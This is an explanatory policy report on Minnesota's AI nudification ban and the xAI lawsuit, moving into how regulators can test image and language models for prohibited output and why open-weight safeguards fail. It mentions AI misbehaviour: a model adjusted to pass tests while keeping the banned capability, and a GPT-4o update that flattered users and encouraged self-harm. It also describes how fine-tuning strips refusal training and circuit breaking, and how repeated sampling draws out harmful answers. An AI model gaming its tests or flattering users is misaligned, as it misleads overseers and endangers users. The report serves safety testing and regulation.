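Minnesota's law allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each picture and has no defence for careful providers, so a legal challenge was likely. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The case, *X.AI v. Ellison*, rests on the US First Amendment, which protects free speech from government.

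### Three rulings in ten weeks

Two days after suing, xAI asked Judge Donovan Frank to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against it. Frank refused an emergency restraining order on 31 July, pointing out that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have protected the company for the rest of the lawsuit. He found that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Irreparable harm is harm that a court could not put right later. Frank did not decide whether the law was constitutional. He called the constitutional issues complex and expected to reach them through the state's motion to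 dismiss the case (quoted in Gizmodo, *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*).

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, halted enforcement while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

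The court did not explain its October order, so it is unclear whether the judges think the law unconstitutional or which clause worried them. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. In another case this year, it required separate proof of irreparable harm even where a free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The October judges therefore presumably found xAI's delay tolerable and its case at least respectable.

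The order may also be narrower than it sounds in the headlines. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI had asked the lower court to bar enforcement against the company. If the Eighth Circuit granted no more than that, Minnesota can still enforce the law against sellers of undressing apps.

### Whether supplying a generator is speech

In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General makes the threshold argument that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because users create the pictures and Grok Imagine, Grok's image feature, is only a tool. xAI had cited a 1983 Supreme Court decision striking down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper, which suggests that a state can violate the First Amendment by burdening the means of expression. The attorney general replies that the plaintiff in that case was a newspaper speaking for itself.

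American courts have treated software as speech in some respects. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Its reasoning also applies poorly to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn the developer's ideas.

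In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did when run. Minnesota relies on this distinction and on a later ruling that compared trafficking in such programs to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops.

The comparison with DeCSS is imperfect because Minnesota defines the forbidden function by what the finished picture shows. DeCSS unlocked a disc the same way whatever film it held, so a court could describe its function without mentioning the film's content. A law against programs that generate criticism of the governor would also regulate a function, but no court would uphold it for that reason.

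Minnesota argues that xAI cannot assert its users' speech interests. The company says it forbids users to nudify real people, so in the state's view it opposes the users it claims to defend. This argument is persuasive for fake nudes made without consent, but weaker for the pictures xAI complains about, such as politicians in comic poses, which both the company and its users may want to be lawful. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar interviewed for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), adds that people have a right to receive information. He expects courts to take years to decide how the rights of companies, users and viewers relate to one another.

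### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

If the law restricts speech, the judge must decide which level of scrutiny to apply. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would protect that interest equally well. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. The state needs a substantial interest that it would serve less well without the law, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

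Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which single out speech because of what it communicates. Minnesota says its law is neutral because it targets harm to victims and treats politicians and pop stars alike. It cites a 2022 Supreme Court decision on billboards, which held that a rule can be neutral even if an official has to read the sign to apply it. xAI probably has the stronger argument on this point, because the billboard rule depended on where the advertised business was, whereas Minnesota's law depends on whether the picture shows an intimate part.

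The law could survive even if Minnesota lost this point. xAI concedes that the state has a compelling interest in protecting people from fake nudes, but argues that existing laws are enough. It points to Minnesota's deepfake statute and to the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images. Minnesota answers that these laws act too late, because a victim is harmed as soon as the picture exists and the laws help only after someone has found the picture or identified its maker.

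Minnesota also cites xAI's own figures as proof that existing laws have failed. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. The company offers these figures as proof of its diligence. They are imperfect evidence for either side because a company that searches harder will report more, and because the federal duty to remove images within 48 hours began only in May 2026, months after the worst of the Grok episode.

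A narrower ban on tools is also a less restrictive alternative, which Minnesota's bucket argument does not address. The EU adopted such a ban in July, with a consent exception and credit for good safeguards. Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota would have to explain why a law with those features would protect its residents less well.

### Overbreadth

Normally people can challenge a law only as it applies to them. The overbreadth doctrine makes an exception for speech by allowing a facial challenge, which is a challenge to the whole law before the state has applied it to anyone. The exception exists because people may stay silent rather than risk a penalty, and then nobody would bring the case.

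A free speech challenge to an entire law is hard to win. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. Suppose a law covers 1,000 pictures a year. If the state may lawfully forbid 980 of them, the law should survive, and someone penalised for one of the other 20 can bring a separate case. If the state may forbid only 500, a court might strike down the whole law. The Supreme Court has not said where between those two figures the threshold lies.

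Minnesota stresses that xAI has counted its illegal pictures but not the lawful ones that the ban would stop, which is a fair criticism because the company has the data. But the state's own best-known number has a similar fault, since the estimate of 3 million sexualised images repeated in its brief includes pictures of people in swimwear. Some of those pictures were cruel, but a court would not treat a bikini picture as obscene, so not all 3 million are clear examples of images the state can constitutionally ban.

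The state also classifies sexual images shared without consent as unprotected speech, citing *State v. Casillas* (2020). In that case, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law on sharing private sexual images because the law passed strict scrutiny, not because the images were unprotected. The court relied on limits in the law's text, including its requirements of intentional conduct and lack of consent and its list of exemptions. The nudification law has none of these three limits.

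One of xAI's examples of satire, according to Gizmodo, is a generated picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers. Minnesota replies that the law exempts parody because it covers only pictures realistic enough to be believed. But the statute's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the individual, and a viewer could know that the two men never wrestled and still believe the thighs are theirs. Minnesota also argues that satirists can make the same picture by hand in Photoshop, where people could more easily tell that it was fake, but a skilled retoucher's version could be just as hard to detect.

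Minnesota took its definition of "intimate parts" from a sexual assault law, where including the inner thigh makes sense because the offence is touching. In a law on pictures, the same definition covers images of people in swimwear or running shorts. The state defends it by contrasting a competitive swimmer who chose to appear in a Speedo with a clothed man whom a program has put into one. The two cases do differ in dignity, but the difference depends on the man's wishes, which are irrelevant under the statute.

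Minnesota's law has no exception for consent, which Kosseff thinks is probably its most important weakness. The state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can still take one, so the law forbids only one way of making it. The state compares her to a teacher who may not buy software to unlock a DVD but can still play the disc in class. This argument works for an ordinary nude photograph, but not for a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, because there is nothing yet to photograph.

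He also criticises the penalty because it applies regardless of what the provider knew or tried to prevent. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. A cautious bookseller would have stocked only books he had read, so customers would have lost access to many lawful ones. Minnesota's penalties are civil, which weakens the comparison, but a penalty of $500,000 per picture would still make most companies cautious.

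xAI has already reacted. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company had altered its image tools in the state before the September ruling. Minnesota takes xAI's ability to switch features off selectively as evidence that obeying the law is cheap. Whether the change supports the state or the company depends on what users lost. If Grok stopped only undressing people, the law worked as intended, but if it stopped editing pictures of people altogether, the law suppressed a good deal of lawful speech.

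### Computer-made images of children

Minnesota's brief goes too far in asserting that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court excluded child pornography from protection because making it involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor, including images made entirely by computer. The Court rejected the government's argument that such images encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people who possess real ones, reasoning that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. States may still ban such images if they are obscene, which requires, among other things, that the work lack serious value.

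The challengers in *Ashcroft* did not contest the clause on altered pictures of real, identifiable children, so the Court did not rule on it. The Court said only that such pictures affect the interests of real children, which brings them closer to the material it had excluded from protection in 1982. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit reviewed the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face on an adult's body in a picture. It held that the picture was not automatically unprotected, since no child had been abused to make it, but upheld the conviction under strict scrutiny.

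Minnesota's law covers only identifiable individuals, so it mostly avoids the problem in *Ashcroft*. Britain's section 72 extends to tools for making drawings of imaginary children, and an American copy would have that problem unless the drafter limited the ban to obscene material.

### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to decide case by case. Vagueness differs from overbreadth, though lawyers often plead them together. The words "inner thigh," for example, are clear but cover too much. Minnesota's exemption for tools that need a "substantial application" of skill is unclear, because the maker of a photo editor with a text box cannot be sure whether it applies.

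xAI's suit concentrates on overbreadth and content discrimination. Vagueness can be a weak ground on its own, as xAI found in California, where it attacked terms such as "dataset" in a law on disclosing training data. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that in March 2026 a judge thought the company unlikely to succeed on any of its constitutional claims. Courts accept some uncertainty at the edges of a statute, and they accept more if it punishes only people who know what they are doing. In *Hoffman Estates*, the drug-pipe case, the Supreme Court noted that a knowledge requirement can reduce vagueness. Minnesota's law lacks one, so a provider that guesses wrongly about the skill exemption cannot plead an honest mistake.

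### Proportionality in the EU

European law addresses some of the same concerns more directly. In recital 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislature accepted that its ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argued that the interference is justified. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. A proportionate measure helps to achieve a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits.

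A European court therefore does not need to decide first whether an image generator is speech, because its provider's freedom to do business is protected either way. Victims' interests also carry more weight than in an American court, which treats a victim's privacy as an interest of the state, because in Europe privacy is a fundamental right of the same rank as free expression. The recital relies on the Charter's rights to dignity, private life, equality between women and men, and the protection of children.

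The legislature argued that the ban was proportionate because of its limits, such as the consent exception and the rule that providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. A fined company could still ask a court to disagree, and its most likely complaint would be the burden of safeguards on a small provider. It would be hard to show that a ban like Minnesota's, which has no consent exception, goes no further than necessary.

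### Drafting choices

Most of xAI's objections have an answer that a drafter can write into the statute, though each answer has a price.

| Objection | Drafting choice | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids pictures that the person shown wants | Exempt pictures made with that person's explicit consent | Providers have to check consent, and users may lie |
| "Intimate part" is too wide | List genitals, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts | Many bikini pictures made against someone's will stay lawful |
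| The law covers satire | Exempt pictures that no reasonable viewer would take as real, judged by the whole scene | Someone can add an absurd background to a humiliating nude |
| The law punishes careful providers | Add a safeguards defence, or require knowledge | Victims of a well-guarded system may get nothing from its provider |
| The law burdens a general creative tool | Cover tools designed or marketed for nudification, and others only if they produce it reliably | Someone has to test the general tools |

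The consent exception deserves priority because it exempts the most sympathetic group of lawful pictures and ties the law to the harm that both sides agree the state may prevent. A narrower list of body parts comes next, since it would take most pictures of swimwear out of the overbreadth comparison.

A legislature should make these repairs itself. Minnesota has suggested that its supreme court could read "intimate part" narrowly, and federal judges would have to follow that reading. A judge can narrow a phrase or strike it out, but is much less likely to add a consent exception or a safeguards defence.

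A defence for providers that use reasonable safeguards makes a law less overbroad but can make it vague, because a provider may not know in advance which safeguards a court will consider reasonable. The law can limit that risk by requiring a regulator to publish a test and treating a provider that passes it as compliant until someone reports a new way around its filters.

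## Testing whether a model can produce prohibited material

A regulator that publishes a test for image generators has to decide what counts as failing. If a model fails whenever it can produce prohibited material at all, nearly every model fails.

### From a yes-or-no question to a measurement

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability of coming next, and the program that runs it usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Suppose each word of a prohibited 100-word paragraph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next. The chance of getting the whole paragraph is then 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>, which is above zero, but nobody will ever see it happen. Similarly, image models start each picture from random noise, so the same request gives a different picture each time.

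Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that nobody can prove that a model will never give a certain picture, and that nobody can try every combination of words and speckle. They therefore measure how hard it is for a particular kind of user to get the picture. A law can do the same if it fixes four things:

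- the success rate, meaning how often a request has to produce prohibited material
- the number of attempts the tester makes
- the skill, time and money the tester may spend on finding requests that work
- whether the tester may modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it or loading an adapter

For example, a rule for photo editors might be that an editor fails if two testers with ordinary computer skills, working for a week without altering the model, find any request that produces prohibited material more than once in 1,000 attempts. People could argue about every figure in this rule, but a provider could run the test before release and have a fair idea of what the regulator would find. The EU's ban uses the test of whether the outcome is "reproducible" without significant technical modification, which covers the first and last items on the list but gives no numbers.

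Creţu and colleagues combine these quantities in one formula. A user's total time is the time spent modifying the model, plus the time per picture multiplied by the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. The developer chooses a total long enough to deter people, such as 20 years. If each picture takes ten seconds, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about 1 in 21 million. But someone who rents a hundred computers can make those attempts in about ten weeks, so a limit in years is of little use unless it also assumes how much the user can spend.

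### How many clean tests are enough

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a request that gives prohibited material once in 10,000 attempts, p is 0.0001, and the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one prohibited picture | Average number of prohibited pictures |
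|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 100 |

If a request produces a prohibited picture once in every 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries it 300 times will probably see none and report that the request is safe. If customers then try it a million times, they will get about 100 prohibited pictures.

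To find how many clean tests would rule out a rate p of 1 in 10,000, the tester solves (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for n. The answer is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or 29,956. For small values of p, this is close to 3 ÷ p, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 attempts without a prohibited picture, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a request with that rate or a higher one would produce none in that many attempts at most 5 per cent of the time. By the same shortcut, 300 clean tests rule out only rates above 1 per cent, and a request just under that rate would give nearly 10,000 prohibited pictures in a million attempts.

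Someone trying to get the picture also needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. On a hosted service, the provider can stop that person much earlier. If it suspends an account after 20 attempts, the user has only a 0.2 per cent chance of success with that account, although Creţu and colleagues note that people can open several. Nobody can limit attempts on a model that people run on their own computers, so the same success rate is more serious there.

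These figures hold only if the checker labels every picture correctly. An automatic checker that misses one prohibited picture in five raises the number of clean tests needed from 30,000 to about 37,500. False alarms also distort the results, and they matter more when prohibited pictures are rarer.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Most safety tests ask a model each question once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead put 313 harmful requests to five language models 10,000 times each, without using tricks to get past safeguards. The single most likely answer from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1 per cent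 to 27.1 per cent.

The number of attempts also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with a few attempts per request, but worse with about 1,000. A regulator that judges safeguards against the state of the art, as the EU's rule requires, therefore has to test competing products with the same number of attempts.

The high percentages depend heavily on the accuracy of the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63 per cent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The models were also fairly small and available for anyone to download, so the figures do not carry over to the leading hosted systems. Still, the study makes it hard to defend certifying a model as safe after asking each question only once.

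Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate rare failures without making 30,000 attempts at every request. They made a deliberately less safe version of each model, collected its answers, and corrected for the difference between the two versions. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a success. This let them estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The tester needs the model's weights, so a provider or an authority with access to them could use this method, but an outsider with an ordinary account could not.

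A popular service receives far more requests than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each request in a sample would bring out a harmful behaviour, then used the way the highest chance rose with sample size to predict it for larger samples. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

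Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast but poor for a legal threshold, since a request forecast to succeed once in 10,000 attempts might actually succeed once in 1,000. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time. They also rely on the assumption that the public will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, but people who want prohibited material adapt when they fail and tell each other what worked. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's success rate by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts are most useful for deciding where to test more thoroughly.

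### The elicitation gap

A successful attempt proves that the model can produce the material under the conditions of the test, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester may not have tried very hard. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model did in a test and what it would have done with better elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how the testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

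Software engineering gives a clear measure of how much a model's results depend on its setup, because a computer can check whether a repair works. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on faults in real programs, and with a simple setup the model fixed about 33 per cent of them. The best public setup with the same model fixed 62.2 per cent. The better setups typically gave the model more tools or computing time, and often included instructions suited to this particular set of problems. Those instructions make the comparison slightly unfair as a measure of general ability but realistic as a measure of misuse, because a person who wants one kind of picture will also tailor the setup to produce it.

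Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers try about as hard as a motivated wrongdoer would. It acknowledges that this gives no clear stopping point, since testers could always improve their attempts, and that trying much harder than any real attacker probably wastes effort. The right level of effort also depends on whom the law targets. Testers need only a phone and a few hours if a ban is aimed at pupils who make fake nude images of classmates, but they need specialist skills and a budget if it is aimed at organised sellers of abuse images.

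A provider that tests its own product has a reason not to try hard enough, because a weak test is cheaper and easier to pass. Someone could also adjust a model so that it passes the test while keeping the ability to produce prohibited material, and the Google DeepMind paper notes that vigorous elicitation helps detect this. A regulator could respond by setting a minimum effort or sending its own testers. Even a test done honestly goes out of date when someone discovers a better way to elicit the material, so a pass should expire, or at least lapse when users report a new way round the safeguards.

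### Pictures that were never in the training data

Inspecting the training data cannot replace testing, because a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two and produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material.

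Creţu and colleagues tested how well it works to remove pictures of children from training data. They trained image models on two public collections of captioned pictures, with and without an automatic filter that removed those pictures. Because the law forbids experiments with real abuse images, they tried to produce a lawful substitute, a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed one.

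The filter made the task only slightly harder. With hand-written requests, a user needed 12 attempts on one filtered model and 9 on the other for a 95 per cent chance of success. When a program improved the requests, the numbers fell to 9 and 7. Needing 12 attempts implies a success rate of more than one in five per attempt, so a regulator could not reasonably say that the model cannot make the picture.

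The best detector in the study found about 94 per cent of the pictures of children in one collection, so thousands stayed in the training data. It is therefore impossible to tell from the experiment how much the model learned from those remaining pictures and how much it pieced together. The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked much older, about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8, which brings many of them close to the age at which raters and courts would disagree about whether they are children. The filter also had drawbacks for lawful users. It wrongly removed 35 per cent of the pictures without children in a sample from that collection, and the filtered models drew mothers who looked older.

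In another test, Creţu and colleagues simulated a filter that removes every example from the training data by using a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Requests alone never produced the character, but further training did. This suggests that a model has to know the parts before it can combine them. But the researchers made only a little over 100 attempts, which by the rule of three excludes only success rates above about 3 per cent.

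They also caution that a real abuse image may be harder or easier to produce than their substitute, a picture of a child in glasses, because most of their pictures showed faces and none involved nudity. A result like theirs is good evidence that a safeguard is weak, but thousands of failed attempts to produce the substitute would have been much weaker evidence that the filtered models were safe.

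### When the test itself is a crime

Researchers used a substitute because a successful test for child abuse images creates such an image, and in many countries making or possessing one is a crime, whatever the reason. UK law expected companies to prevent this output. But the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged in November 2025 that companies are "legally blocked" from testing for this material, for extreme pornography or for intimate images made without consent, or "face significant legal risk" if they do.

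Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides a defence for authorised testers. It can cover investigating whether somebody made or adapted a tool for producing prohibited material, and testing whether a tool could be used to produce it. The first matches the wording of section 72, which depends on what a tool is for. The second is a test of capability, which a developer needs for an ordinary model that nobody designed for abuse. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can also use the defence to let organisations possess abuse-image generators to study them.

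Ministers' power to create this defence took effect on 29 June 2026, but the power alone does not authorise anyone. The government must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and can then authorise each tester without a vote. It can set conditions, make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), a minister promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards". The government said it left the details to regulations because the technology changes quickly and gaps in authorisation could leave dangerous tools untested.

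AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, are the likely testers, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). A group of experts is to help design safeguards that prevent leaks and protect the welfare of researchers who view the results. The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, so a provider can avoid finding out what its model can produce. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

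The EU left the matter largely to its member states. Under recital 13 of its regulation, the ban's exception for red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, depends on national law giving the tester a defence for handling abuse material. A company testing its model to comply with the ban could therefore act lawfully in one member state and commit a crime by running the same test in another, even though the ban is the same in both.

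American testers have had less protection. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a federal statute on obscene images of child abuse applies to computer-generated pictures, so a picture of an imaginary child may still be illegal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has urged Congress to create a safe harbour for companies that test their models responsibly. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal, and she repeated it in the New York Times after the Grok episode. Newser reports that she compared the situation with computer security, where the Justice Department didn't protect good-faith researchers until 2022. That protection is a prosecution policy, which a later administration could withdraw, so a statute would be safer for testers.

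OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states for a similar safe harbour and for clarity on when a failed attempt to make abuse images is a crime. The two need to go together because, if entering a prompt is already an offence, a safe harbour that covers only the resulting images would not protect a tester whose prompts the system always refuses.

One reasonable doubt about a safe harbour is that someone who collects abuse images might claim to be testing. That is a good argument for authorising testers in advance, as Britain plans to do. Another doubt is whether careless companies would use it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but questions whether xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour removes an excuse for not testing, but a legislature that wants the tests done would have to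 add a duty to test.

Outside researchers face a further obstacle because providers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to obtain harmful output. As *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains, a researcher who tests a system without permission therefore breaks the contract. The paper proposes protecting independent researchers as well as companies. Government authorisation would not by itself settle a dispute with the provider.

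### Testing without making the material

Testing whether a model can produce intimate images of adults is easier to do lawfully, at least where the law depends on consent. A provider can ask adult volunteers for photographs and explicit permission to make nude versions, then measure how often its filters fail. The resulting images are not prohibited, because the people in them consented. The provider should try to recruit volunteers of varied ages and skin colours, since a filter may work better on some bodies than others.

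For child abuse images, a tester without authorisation has to rely on indirect evidence. The tester can use a lawful substitute, such as the child in glasses, or check separately whether the model can draw realistic children and adult nudity. A model that can do only one is less likely to be able to combine them. If it can do both, as many general models can, the result justifies stronger safeguards but doesn't prove that the model can combine them. A statute that treated the two abilities as proof would ban models that can draw lawful images of each kind, even if they can't produce the prohibited material.

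A provider that hosts its model can also test its request filter with the image generator switched off, so that the filter accepts or rejects each request but no picture is produced. This does not show what the model would have drawn. It also cannot test the second safeguard, a check on finished pictures, because that test needs pictures. The requests themselves still carry legal risk where the law punishes attempts.

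A tester can sometimes measure how likely a model is to produce harmful text without having it generate any. Jones and colleagues mostly did this by calculating the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. The method suits a known piece of dangerous text, but it can miss equally harmful answers that are worded differently.

### What a provider should document

A regulator that receives only the sentence "we tested the system and found no prohibited material" has learned almost nothing. The provider should supply enough detail for another team to repeat the test. For an invented photo editor, the record might look like this:

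| What to document | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What the testers tested | Version 4.2 of the editor with all its filters on; the model without filters in a separate test |
| What counted as a success | A realistic picture in which two of three reviewers saw an identifiable person's intimate parts |
| How reliable the checking was | The automatic checker missed 6 of 100 known examples and wrongly flagged 2 of 1,000 harmless pictures |
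| Which requests they used | 200 requests in six languages, including 40 from reports of misuse |
| Attempts and results | 3,000 attempts per request; 12 prohibited pictures |
| Effort | Two specialists for three weeks, with a budget of €40,000 |
| Modification | The testers did not alter the weights or add adapters |
| Legal basis | Adult volunteers' written consent; a lawful substitute for images of children |
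| What happened next | The provider changed a filter and repeated all 200 requests |

Testing in several languages matters because a filter trained mostly on English may fail in others. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, advises testers to use several languages and, within the law, to imitate how offenders behave.

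The provider should also break the results down by request. In the example, 12 prohibited pictures in 600,000 attempts is an average of 1 in 50,000. But if 9 of the 12 came from a single request, that request succeeded about once in every 333 attempts. Once somebody posts it on a forum, other users can produce prohibited pictures at that higher rate.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. If the provider changes its filter and repeats the bad request 3,000 times without the filter failing, it has ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts. The provider should also try reworded versions, because the filter may have learned to block only the original wording. The regulator should see the requests that worked but publish only the success rates, the effort involved and the repairs, since a public list of working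 requests would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

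## Releasing a model with open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to get its safeguards right beforehand, because it cannot alter the copies people have downloaded. If it only hosted the model, it could change a filter, test the change and try again if it failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

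Under a capability standard, the developer of an open-weight model has to predict what other people will be able to do with it after they modify it. The developer does not know what tools for modifying models will exist in two years.

### What survives a download

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and suspend the user | Lost |
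| Filters on requests and outputs | Every request passes through them | Users can switch them off |
| Refusal training | Stops many plain requests | A little fine-tuning removes it |
| Training meant to resist tampering | Adds some protection | Usually fails within several hundred steps of fine-tuning |
| Removing material from the training data | The model has less to draw on | Lasts longest, but users can teach the model what is missing |

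Refusal training is weak because it changes how a model responds without erasing what the model has learned. Some researchers have tried to make it last by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusting the weights so that the attacks are less effective. Others use "circuit breaking", which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

Developers often report that these methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The difference is probably because each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, while outsiders choose their own. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of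 steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a method that withstands that many might not be much of an obstacle.

### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion words and word fragments. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. For another model, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

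The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as safeguards added only by later training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, but did not affect the filtered models. A company adapting a model for its own work could therefore remove circuit breaking accidentally.

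The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker would be the data, since the documents and tests used in the study cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstracts.

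These results are encouraging for biology but less so for nudification. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and not on general tendencies such as abusive language. Drawing a naked body is not clearly in either category, but the training data is certainly easier to get than the rare expert texts needed to teach a model virology. Someone can collect thousands of nude pictures in an afternoon. The model also doesn't need to have learned the victim's likeness, because the user supplies her photograph. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, further training enabled a model to draw a cartoon character that was absent from its original training data. Filtering an open image model's training data should therefore do more to stop a pupil who only types requests than someone willing to fine-tune the model.

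### OpenAI's attack on its own model

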